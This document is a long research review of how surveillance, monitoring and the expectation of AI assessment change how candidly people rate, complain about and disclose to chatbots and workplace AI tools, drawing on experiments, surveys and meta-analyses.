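Festic and colleagues estimate that the effect on comfort with sharing opinions varied between individuals, from about half a point less comfortable to 0.17 points more. They suggest that those who became more comfortable may have been showing *reactance*, the urge to assert a freedom that seems under threat. An AI user who resents a monitor might likewise complain more forcefully.

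The researchers later interviewed 33 participants in groups, and all of them reported adjusting what they do online. Some thought they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. The experiment could also measure only the effect of one more article, because participants already lived with online surveillance and any caution they brought with them was present in both conditions.

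### A reminder in Kazakhstan

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, studied Kazakhstan, where speaking out carries a more obvious risk. The government monitors social media and targets journalists and dissidents, and in 2019 it made people install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. In November 2023, Karpa surveyed 5,025 people online. Before the main questions, one group read that the government might be able to access information about online activity, a second read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a third got only the standard instructions.

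All participants then said whether they thought three things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, served as a placebo. People could choose "prefer not to answer" for any question.

Reminding people of surveillance raised the refusal rate on the three sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, from about 31%. It did not change the rate for the question about working hours. Assuring people of privacy had no measurable effect, perhaps because losing privacy matters more to people than gaining it, or because the message was too similar to the ordinary instructions.

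The effect varied a lot between questions and between groups of respondents. The protest question accounted for most of it. The change on sanctions was not significant, and the change on the invasion was borderline. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa attributes this gap to well-informed people knowing better which questions are dangerous. He also offers a simpler possibility, that people who followed only domestic media already refused so often that a reminder could add little.

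The effect on survey results depends on which opinions people withhold. After the reminder, the share of respondents who called the invasion "not justified" fell by 4.2 points, while the share who called it "justified" rose by 0.9. Among those who still answered, support for the invasion rose from about 37% to 40%. On protests, both answers became less common and the balance shifted by only about a point. These are raw percentages, and chance may account for some of the difference, but they illustrate how a population can look more favourable towards something than it is when slightly more people decline to answer.

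### Surveys and null results

Festic and colleagues also gave their participants a longer survey at the end of the six weeks. Daoust-Braun and colleagues analysed 898 of these responses to test the steps in the model by Büchi, Festic and Latzer. People who noticed surveillance more often in daily life also reported holding back more, but the links were weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 for searching, 0.09 for expressing opinions and 0.13 for disclosing personal information (0 would mean no association).

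There was less support for the model's middle step, the expectation of harm. If people hold back because they expect harm, that expectation should account for much of the link between noticing surveillance and holding back. Its effect was significant only for searching, where it accounted for about 15% of the link. A stronger need to communicate, or a stronger sense that others expected it, did not protect people from holding back.

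The survey questioned participants only once, so it can't show which came first, and they had just spent six weeks reading articles about surveillance. Participants also read that the possibility of surveillance deters some internet users before being asked how often this applied to them. That wording encourages agreement, which may be one reason self-reports suggest a stronger chilling effect than experiments do. In an earlier Swiss survey cited by Festic and colleagues, 20% to 45% of respondents, depending on the activity, said that surveillance had made them hold back.

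Some studies found little or no self-censorship. In 2024, Maaß, Wortelker and Rott examined more than seven million comments on ten German Facebook pages to see what changed when a law against online hate speech took effect. According to the summary by Festic and colleagues, the share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but neither the number of comments nor their tone suggested self-censorship. This result deserves weight because public comments are closer to feedback than ratings of comfort are. It doesn't rule out that some people stopped commenting while others took their place.

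In another experiment published in 2024, Stubenvoll and Binder taught some of their 500 Austrian students, mostly women, facts about data collection and others how to protect their privacy. Neither lesson had a significant effect on behaviour, and the students who learned the facts reported less chilling over time. Taken with the Swiss experiment, this suggests that an alarming story and a plain explanation may have different effects. If so, a news report about an arrest could make chatbot users more guarded than a notice explaining how the company reviews chats would.

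People can also get used to being watched, or fail to react at all. *How we browse* (2021) describes a study in which participants agreed to install a program that recorded their web browsing for two weeks. The researchers expected people to be more careful at first, so they compared the first week with the second. They found little sign of a change, and only 2 of 31 participants said they had altered their behaviour. People who agree to install such a program are probably not very worried about it, so the result is weak evidence about more anxious people.

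### Warnings inside a chatbot

No experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that an AI is monitoring their emotions or flagging their statements changes their ratings of it or their complaints about it. The closest studies are about what users disclose to a chatbot.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students doing everyday tasks, such as searching a housing contract or summarising emails, in a copy of ChatGPT. The material contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. In a second session, one to four days later, a privacy panel appeared whenever a student pressed send on a message containing such details. The panel highlighted the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them less specific.

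Eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy without the panel. When it was present, four began to cut some sensitive details before sending their messages. Nine students tried to send details that the panel flagged. Three of them disguised all of the flagged details, five disguised some and one sent them all unchanged. Only one student looked for sensitive information that the panel had missed.

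The study had too few participants to show how common such behaviour is. Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The panel warned people about what they were sending, but did not suggest that anyone was watching them.

The students mostly kept a detail when they thought the chatbot needed it for the task, and removed it when they thought it irrelevant. Someone reporting a bad answer could remove more, because she gains little from including the details, even though the developer may need them to reproduce the fault. A warning that hardly changes how people use a chatbot could therefore still lead them to leave useful evidence out of their complaints.

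*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment on how people feel about confiding in a chatbot, depending on whether they expect it to remember them. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger who knew nothing about the user, and the other as a companion who would get to know them over several chats. Both then asked factual or emotional questions. The experiment does not show whether people would criticise a chatbot.

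### From searching and answering to rating

In Karpa's study, about 69% of respondents answered the sensitive questions when they got no reminder. The reminder lowered that by 3.3 points, or roughly one answer in 20. In the study by Nam and colleagues, Google developers rated 0.6% of their turns with the coding assistant. If those ratings fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop to 0.57%, a change that would be hard to notice.

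The true figure could be lower. An AI company can close a user's account or, in rare cases, contact the police, but few users have as much to fear from a complaint as a critic of the Kazakh government does. The figure could also be higher. Karpa's respondents had to click something whether they answered or refused, but a chatbot user has to interrupt what she is doing to give feedback, so a slight worry might be enough to stop her. Many users also know little about monitoring, and learning about it may affect them more than another reminder affected people in Switzerland or Kazakhstan.

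The subject of the feedback probably matters more than the average effect. A thumbs-down for code that doesn't run is more like Karpa's question about working hours, where the reminder didn't change people's answers, than his question about protests. But someone who wants to report that a chatbot gave her bad advice about illegal drugs, or encouraged her suicidal thoughts, has to reveal what she asked about. Such reports are rare, and they are among those a safety team most needs.

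Who holds back also matters. In Kazakhstan, the reminder had the strongest effect on people who followed foreign media, although they were normally the most willing to answer, with a refusal rate about 12 points lower than other people's. Developers depend on a similar minority, such as the users whose detailed reports helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code. Those users would probably be among the first to hear about a monitor.

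## Self-presentation to human and machine evaluators

People also soften their answers to avoid being rude, even when the person asking can't hurt them. Reeves and Nass (1996), who studied how people react to computers and other media, gave an everyday example. If either of them phoned a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less kind if someone else phoned.

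*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good to whoever receives them. Some of these answers flatter the respondent, as when a man understates how much he drinks, and others flatter the person asking. Whereas a chilling effect leads a frightened user to avoid subjects that could get her into trouble, a polite user may discuss any subject and still rate an assistant higher than she thinks it deserves, which is directed misreporting. Promising the polite user that a complaint will have no consequences doesn't help, because she never expected any.

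A chatbot that asks users to rate its last answer is in the same position as the author on the phone, but only if people are polite to software too.

### Politeness to computers

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested the title question in two experiments with 30 people each. A computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture and then set a 12-question test. It marked the same eight questions correct for everyone and displayed praise for its own teaching, which made the polite response obvious. Participants then rated how well adjectives such as "helpful" and "competent" described the session. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical computer elsewhere, and some on paper.

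People who rated a computer on that same computer gave it the highest marks. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies because they expected honest opinions to differ more than polite ones. A second experiment, with computers that spoke, had the same result.

Nass and his colleagues concluded that people automatically apply social rules to computers, an idea known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in these experiments did so even when they denied that a computer deserved social treatment. Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation, that the brain responds to anything with social cues as if it were a person because only living creatures behaved socially for most of human history. If they are right, thirty years of getting used to computers should not have changed this response.

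Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment using the original scripts with 132 people, mostly young women, at a Dutch university. In the original, ratings averaged 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on a different one. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was −0.03 (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

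The original groups had only ten people each, and studies that small tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume all computers share data through the cloud, so participants may have been polite on both machines. This fits the replication's averages, which are both close to the original study's polite average, though comparing ratings collected decades apart is unreliable.

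Studies of other devices have given mixed results. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried out handheld computers or a smartphone, and listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. In similar comparisons by researchers in Germany, people did not rate a smartphone or a humanoid robot significantly better when it asked about itself than when another of the researchers' devices asked, although they were harsher about the smartphone when they answered on their own phones. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer treat computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still do, probably because younger people are more used to computers.

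No one seems to have directly replicated the politeness result with a current chatbot. The original computers followed fixed rules and met each participant once, whereas a chatbot holds a conversation and may remember the user. Heyselaar suspects that people are polite to technology while it is new. If so, people may be somewhat polite to chatbots now and become less so over time.

The indirect evidence suggests a small effect on self-presentation. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI interviewing, cites a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a more conversational survey chatbot but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. Tourangeau (2001) discussed the claim that a computer's voice alone can trigger gender stereotypes. He and his colleagues tested human-like cues such as pictures and voices in three studies,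 each with more than 1,000 people. They found only one significant effect on socially desirable answers, and it was very small.

*MimiTalk* (2025) compared human-led and AI-led interviews about using AI in academic research. It suggests that an AI interviewer may draw more optimistic opinions of AI from people in technical fields. But the study compared cases, so the interviewees may already have held different opinions.

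People are rarely polite to chatbots in ordinary use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of 250,000 conversations and found that users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving terse commands with no softening. They were polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and excessively apologetic in 0.4%. People who give curt orders could still be generous when asked for an evaluation, which is what the experiment by Nass and colleagues measured. Still, politeness seems unlikely to greatly inflate the ratings of a plain text assistant. It may matter more for a product with a voice, a name and a personality.

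### Looking analytical for an AI

A job applicant has a stronger motive than politeness. She wants the evaluator to choose her, so she has to guess what the evaluator likes. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 people and found that those who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical side and played down their intuition. The researchers call this the *AI assessment effect*. These are five of the studies:

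| Study | Participants | What they did | Under AI rather than human assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 freelancers applying for an advertised job | Rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 against 4.02 (d = 0.25) |
| 1 | 513 online participants | Imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task | More analytical (d = 0.44) and less intuitive (d = 0.43) |
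| 2 | 1,166 people from a representative US sample | Imagined applying for a job | More analytical (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 1,138 online participants | Described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart | More analytical (d = 0.26 between people, 0.41 within the same person) |
| 4 | 1,789 online participants | Ranked eight of their own traits to get into a research pool | Ranked analytical traits higher (r = 0.11) |

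The effect is small to moderate, and smaller where people had something real to gain. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment in the pilot. Study 4 is more convincing because participants knew that the ranking would decide whether they got into the pool. The median participant under AI assessment ranked the four analytical traits two places higher in total, equivalent to moving one trait up two places.

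People presented themselves as more analytical to AI because they believed it prefers analytical traits more strongly than humans do. On a seven-point scale, participants in Study 1 rated an AI's preference for these traits at 5.79 and a human's at 4.19. In a later study, participants who had to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong then ranked their traits much as people did for a human assessor. Another group presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did, after researchers told them it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions.

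In Study 3, the researchers considered a hypothetical employer who accepts everyone scoring above 6 out of 7 on analytical approach. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. The researchers chose the cut-off, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The percentage also leaves out people who would pass only under human assessment. Someone near the cut-off can score above it one day and below it four days later by chance, which presumably accounts for some of the 27%.

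The averages in Study 3 are a better guide to how much people exaggerate. Participants scored 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If the unassessed score is roughly accurate, people embellished for both assessors, and more than twice as much for the AI. In the University of St.Gallen's press release *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), De Bellis summed up the research as "We become what we believe AI wants to see", which overstates a shift of less than half a point.

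People may change their behaviour even if they only suspect that an algorithm is assessing them. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. The company had not told them who or what made the assessment, and Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes the company's software as not using AI. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, although the correlation was only 0.12.

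Expecting an AI to judge the work also changes how people do paid tasks like those that produce training data. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs and paid a bonus for the best ones. Half the workers read that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and half that a human would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions on average (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse, depending on who or what graded them. These workers were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, including other chatbots.

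The experiment doesn't measure candour, because a caption contains no opinion to hide. But annotators often have to explain their ratings in writing. If they expect an AI to check those explanations, they may give the developer longer but less thoughtful ones, or submit a chatbot's text as their own.

### Emotional complaints

The belief that AI favours logic could also affect how people write complaints, though none of these studies tested this. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her father's death and gets a callous reply. If she thinks software will process her complaint, she may write that the answer "ignored relevant context" and leave out that it made her cry. Her complaint would be accurate, but a safety team reading it would take the reply for a minor lapse.

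Removing emotion from feedback does little harm when the fault is technical. A programmer who replaces "this is driving me insane" with the line number of the bug writes a better report. But for a companion app, or a general chatbot that people use when upset, users' distress is often the main thing the developer needs to know about. Participants in Study 3 also played down ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI to assess them. Annotators who expect the same might leave out moral objections to an answer, thinking that only factual ones count.

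Affect monitoring could reverse this. A notice that software detects emotions gives users much the same information that researchers gave the participants who then became less analytical. Users might put the emotion back into their complaints, or fake it. The people in the experiments were trying to win a place, whereas someone who wants a refund may decide that anger will get a faster response. Whether she plays her anger up or down depends on what she thinks the system rewards.

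### Confiding in machines

People usually answer embarrassing questions more honestly without a human interviewer. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, and asked about their academic records, including the bad parts. They checked the answers against the university's files. Graduates admitted more and answered more accurately on the web than to an interviewer, with the automated telephone system in between. The check against university files makes this better evidence than most research on candour, which has to assume that less flattering answers are truer.

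An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes a similar pattern in customer feedback. Customers were asked the same questions in several ways, including one-to-one interviews, telephone calls, paper forms and web surveys. Answers counted as candid if people reported known problems and complained about service known to be poor. The most candid answers came from people using their own computers, and answers became kinder with more human contact. This is a trade article, and the customers who answered by computer may have differed from the others to begin with, but it is one of the few comparisons that deal with complaints.

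Automation doesn't always make people more candid. Tirumala and colleagues cite one study in which people surveyed through automated telephone menus gave more extreme positive answers than people surveyed in other ways, and another that found more misreporting and more unanswered questions. Such menus are tedious, and people who want to end the call may press whichever button comes first.

Research on virtual interviewers separates the technology from what people believe about it. Lucas and colleagues (2014) had participants talk to an animated character in a health-screening interview. Some believed that a person was controlling it, and others that it was automated. The researchers' companion paper, *It's only a computer* (2014), predicted that people would worry less about disclosure and about the impression they made if they were dealing with a virtual human, and the study supported this.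 According to a summary by the research software company Causal Map, believing that the interviewer was automated made people less afraid to disclose things and more willing to do so. They also showed sadness more intensely, which matters here because an affect monitor would miss masked emotion.

Two older experiments suggest the same thing. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to appease or engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz had a computer give everyone the same scripted replies in a text conversation, but told some participants that the replies came from a person in the next room. The researchers present their results as a challenge to the idea that people treat computers like people.

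Recent work with language models is encouraging but mostly measures how people feel about the interview. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an open-source platform for AI-led interviews. Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that half of their respondents would prefer an AI for another such interview, 15% would prefer a human and 35% didn't mind. He said people felt the AI would not judge them. If the chatbot itself asked for that preference, some respondents may have answered out of politeness. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as money and crime with an AI as with a person, but nobody in the first wave and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable.

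In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small language model, and compared what they wrote. The interviews took about the same time, but the model asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more in total. Their answers to individual questions were, if anything, shorter, and writing more doesn't mean they were more honest. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. Ignoring a person who is waiting for a reply is awkward, so an AI may make it easier to skip a question as well as to say something embarrassing.

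All of this evidence except the Quirk's article concerns what people say about themselves. Admitting to a chatbot that you drink too much is different from telling it that its advice about drinking was poor. But the studies suggest that people will share the background to such a complaint, which often contains the most sensitive details, if they believe no person is listening.

### The bogus pipeline

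Psychologists have also made people more candid by persuading them that lying is pointless. In 1971, Jones and Sigall described a procedure called the *bogus pipeline*. The experimenter attaches electrodes to a participant and tells him that the machine detects his true attitudes from tiny muscle responses. To convince him, the experimenter asks a few questions and the machine shows the right answers, which the researchers secretly copied from a questionnaire he filled in earlier. He then has to predict what the machine will show for the question the researchers care about, such as his opinion of an ethnic minority. The machine can't detect anything, but he believes that a polite lie would expose him as both prejudiced and dishonest.

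In a meta-analysis of two decades of these experiments, Roese and Jamieson (1993) found that, overall, people gave less socially desirable answers when they believed the machine worked. Researchers usually interpret this as greater truthfulness, which is reasonable, though they can rarely verify people's attitudes independently. A nervous participant could also admit to more prejudice than he has, in case the machine's reading indicates it.

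This implies that affect monitoring gives developers more honest ratings than they would get without it, the opposite of what the evidence on chilling effects suggests. A user who believes that a voice assistant can hear her irritation gains nothing by claiming to be satisfied, so she might as well say what annoyed her.

This depends on her believing that the monitor works. Jones and Sigall staged a convincing demonstration, but an AI company would have to rely on its technology or its reputation. Tirumala and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI voice interviewers converted speech to text and so lost the speaker's tone, and that research on automated emotion detection had mixed results. A monitor that reads text is even easier to fool, because the user chooses every word. Anyone who has seen the list of swear words from Claude Code's leaked source can avoid using them. The bogus pipeline is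 therefore more relevant to voices, faces and bodily signals than to typed messages.

The participants in those experiments also had to answer. A chatbot user can close the window.

Warning people about detection may have little effect if being detected has no consequences. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned 12 of them that software would scan their work for AI-written text. Both groups copied almost all of their text from the chatbot, and their texts did not differ on any feature he measured. Judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time, slightly more than chance. That could easily be a fluke, because all 1,999 judgements came from the same 41 texts. Tabach contrasts this with studies of plagiarism software in universities. In one, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive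 year groups after a medical school introduced the software together with penalties. In another, it fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after students received a warning.

Almog and colleagues used a milder incentive. They asked the caption writers whether they had used a tool such as ChatGPT, and offered an extra dollar if the answer matched the prediction of AI-detection software. The bonus rewards honesty only if the software is accurate. Otherwise it pays people to guess how software will assess them, as the applicants did when they tried to look analytical.

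### Audience, consequences and detection

The findings conflict less after accounting for who people thought would ultimately see their answers, what consequences those answers could have, and whether anyone could catch a lie. This explanation is after the fact, and no experiment has varied all three factors, but it fits most of the results.

The audience matters most for embarrassing facts. The graduates who answered on the web had no interviewer to disappoint, and the people who thought the animated interviewer was automated believed they were dealing only with a program. The politeness experiments differ because the computer was both the audience and the subject of the questions. People who don't see a computer as having feelings have no reason to flatter it, which would explain why the effect is so hard to replicate.

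When a decision depends on the answer, people are no longer more candid with a machine. Applicants want to be selected, so they adapt to whatever they think the assessor rewards. In another study by Goergen and colleagues, participants read that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision. They presented themselves as more analytical than people facing only a human but less analytical than people facing only an AI, which suggests that they were adapting to both.

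The risk of being caught pushes people towards the truth when lying would be worse for them than answering honestly. Participants in a bogus pipeline study risk only embarrassment, so they are better off admitting to an unpopular opinion than being caught lying about it. If the truth could lead to a closed account or a visit from the police, an accurate monitor gives people a reason to say nothing. Affect monitoring could then produce franker feedback from those who still answer but less feedback overall. A developer who looked only at the quality of complaints would miss this drop and think that the monitor had helped.

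Most ratings of chatbots involve little pressure of this kind. A programmer who gives a thumbs-down to broken code has no reason to lie, because she probably imagines no human reader, expects no consequences and has an opinion that nobody can disprove. A notice that employees may read conversations, such as the one Christakis recommends, changes the audience from a program to a person. It could therefore make people less candid about embarrassing subjects, even if they fear no consequences.

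Annotators are under more pressure because checks on their work can expose careless answers. But a check that compares one annotator's answers with those of other annotators or an AI detects disagreement rather than insincerity. An annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority would fail it, and could pass by reporting an opinion she doesn't hold.

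## Monitoring of performance and emotion at work

An employee who criticises an AI tool has to consider her employer as well as the tool's developer, whereas a consumer who dislikes a chatbot can usually switch to another. Suppose a company gives its call-centre staff an assistant that suggests replies, and one agent notices that it often gets the refund rules wrong. If she corrects it in the chat or rates it badly, her manager may be able to see that she did. He may also have chosen the product, and he can give her a poor appraisal or dismiss her.

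Paid annotators are in a similar position, because the firm that collects their judgements also decides whether to offer them more work. Developers get much of their feedback from these two groups, so a loss of candour at work could do the most damage.

### Why employees keep quiet

Employees had reasons to keep quiet long before employers used software to monitor them. Speaking up is risky and no job description requires it, according to *Empowered to Break the Silence*. Colleagues may see a person who speaks up as hostile or give her a worse appraisal. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists management habits that discourage employees further, such as ignoring their suggestions or treating dissent as disloyalty when deciding on promotions.

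Researchers distinguish between silence out of fear and silence out of resignation. *I feel I have no voice*, a paper about hospital doctors in Ireland, calls the fearful kind *defensive* silence, in which the employee weighs the risks and decides that saying nothing is safest. In *acquiescent* silence, she would like to speak but expects nothing to change. Monitoring should mainly increase defensive silence, because it gives the employer a record of who said what. Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, warns that employers can use automated monitoring to discipline workers. An agent who has given up on management would probably not report the refund errors even if nobody were watching her.

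### Performance, stress and job satisfaction

Most research on workplace monitoring is about *electronic performance monitoring*, in which an employer uses technology to record and analyse how people do their jobs, for example by counting keystrokes, recording calls or tracking vehicles. Two meta-analyses combine the results of dozens of studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples.

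Both teams expressed their results as correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
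| Counterproductive behaviour | No estimate | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

The figures in the middle column predate the final ones, which Ravid's team published in 2023 in the journal version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*.

Both analyses found that monitored people are somewhat more stressed. If half of a group were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations between the halves, which is small. Neither team found a clear effect on overall performance, although Ravid and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and how well people carried out their core tasks. König told Scientific American that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume". He had reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review, which is not independent of the 2022 meta-analysis because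 he worked on both.

Results vary widely around these averages. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (0.00) but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. They think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects, which is plausible because a student who sorts pegs for five minutes has no job to lose. But most of the workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, and employers may monitor the most stressful jobs most closely. The correlation with stress was also higher where the monitoring system gave workers feedback (0.27, against −0.02 without it). Feedback may remind workers that they are being monitored.

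In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, workers were more satisfied (0.38) and thought the monitoring fairer (0.22) when their employer explained it more fully. This seems to support telling employees exactly what an AI tool records. But it may not make them more candid, since a worker can think monitoring is fair and still be careful about what she types.

Neither team measured whether monitored people speak up less. The nearest outcome is what Ravid and colleagues call contextual performance, which usually means helping the organisation beyond one's own tasks, and its correlation with monitoring was −0.01. This could include both speaking up and helping a colleague, which monitoring might affect differently. The counterproductive behaviour that Siegel and colleagues studied includes loafing and humiliating co-workers, so it is weak evidence about honest complaints. Ravid and colleagues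 also found few studies of systems that monitor thoughts, feelings or bodily signals, which they consider the most invasive kind. The evidence on stress comes mainly from older and simpler technology, and half the studies in the other analysis date from 2009 or earlier.

### Criticism of an AI monitor

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, report two experiments at a US university in which students thought up ideas while either an AI or a research assistant appeared to watch them. The students who disliked the monitoring most were not the ones who complained least, as they would have been if monitoring simply silenced people.

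In the first of these experiments, 157 students met on Zoom and worked in groups on themes for an amusement park. For some of them, the meeting included an account called "AI Technology Feed", which the researchers had created and which had no special ability to assess ideas. The other students met a research assistant who would check on them. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for the park and could comment on the study afterwards.

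About 31% of the students in the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% in the human group. Students in the AI group also came up with fewer ideas when working alone, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4. Several of their comments were feedback a developer would want. One student wrote that the AI "wasn't that accurate", and another that it went off when people were only trying to think.

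The comparison was flawed because the human assistant came into the room to deliver the message, while the AI sent text and stayed throughout. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a second experiment with 117 students, in which both monitors appeared as a name on the screen, stayed for the whole task and sent the same written message. Criticism was rarer than in the first experiment, but the AI group still criticised the surveillance more often (seven of 60 students, against none of 57 in the human group). The AI group again produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7).

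Schlund and Zitek argue that people feel less autonomous when an algorithm monitors them because they expect it to misread them, and that they then criticise it to regain some control. In the second experiment, students under AI surveillance reported less autonomy, and students who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticise. Reduced autonomy did not explain why the students under AI surveillance produced fewer ideas.

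Politeness could also explain part of the gap. Students monitored by a research assistant may have been just as annoyed as those monitored by software, but less willing to call the monitoring unfair because that would insult the assistant. On this reading, the experiments show that people criticise a machine more readily than a person, much as they more readily admit embarrassing facts to a machine.

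The results count against the idea that people under AI surveillance automatically stop criticising, but they don't show that monitoring increases complaints. Everyone in these experiments was monitored, so it is unclear how much the students would have criticised the task without monitoring. The students also had almost nothing to lose, because they were taking part for course credit or a $5 gift card and no one could sack them. Their comments went to researchers, whereas the call-centre agent has to complain to the people who installed the monitor.

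Workers' reactions to monitoring may depend on what they think it is for. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people rated their intention to quit at 5.20 out of 7 under an algorithm and 4.92 under a person, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the purpose was to help them improve, the ratings were lower, at 4.34 and 4.55 respectively. The stated purpose affected intention to quit more than whether an algorithm or a person analysed the calls.

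Raveendhran and Fast (2021) similarly propose that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe no human is involved, because it then feels more like information than control. Schlund and Zitek cite Raveendhran and Fast's finding that people accepted behaviour tracking more readily when the feedback came from an algorithm rather than a person. An employer might therefore get franker feedback on an AI assistant by promising to keep the logs away from managers. But employees would have to believe that promise, and they know that a company can change its policy.

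### Emotion recognition and masking

Employers can also buy software that infers how their staff feel from faces, voices, bodily signals or written messages. Suppliers promote it as a way to improve wellbeing, productivity or security. Consumer chatbots use similar techniques, but employees may have no practical way to refuse their employer's software.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 US workers for roughly 90 minutes each about software that detects emotions. Six of them knew that their employer used such software on them. The other nine described the monitoring they already had, such as cameras, and the interviewers asked them to imagine that it could also detect emotions. To avoid steering the workers, the interviewers used words such as "surveillance" only after the worker had said them.

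The workers regarded emotion monitoring as a deep violation of privacy. Some of what they described was *emotional labour*, which means managing one's feelings, or the display of them, as part of a job, as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger. Roemmich and colleagues concluded that emotion software may enforce such displays, and that workers may also put them on to keep their real feelings private.

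That second motive matters for feedback because it could lead people to mask their emotions even where nobody requires them to seem cheerful. A call-centre agent has to sound cheerful to customers. If software also reads her messages to an AI assistant, she may start to sound cheerful there too, and the developer would lose a sign that the assistant annoys her. The study's 15 interviews, nine of them about an imagined system, are enough to identify this motive but not to show how common it is.

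An online survey of 318 adults in South Korea, published in 2026, tried to measure the connection. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered how far they felt that AI was watching their emotions, how much they censored their feelings, and how much they hid the outward signs. The researcher treated self-censorship as an intention that comes before masking, and estimated each step separately:

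- Each extra point of perceived surveillance went with 0.50 points more self-censorship.
- Each extra point of self-censorship went with 0.60 points more masking.

Multiplying the two gives an *indirect effect* of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.42. Perceived surveillance also had a direct link of 0.20 with masking that did not run through self-censorship. Among people who were especially sensitive about privacy, the indirect effect was 0.45.

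The survey measured all of these at one time, so it cannot show which came first or whether one led to the next. People who habitually hide their feelings might be quicker to notice that their emotions are being monitored. Anxious people might feel watched, censor themselves and mask their emotions without any of these causing the others. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which raises all the scores together.

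The narrow interval indicates how precisely the survey estimated the association, but not what produced it, because the researcher calculated it by resampling the same 318 sets of answers 5,000 times. Masking and self-censorship were strongly correlated (0.60), so a similar calculation with masking placed first might look just as convincing. To show cause, a researcher would have to tell a randomly chosen group that emotion software was running and compare their behaviour with everyone else's.

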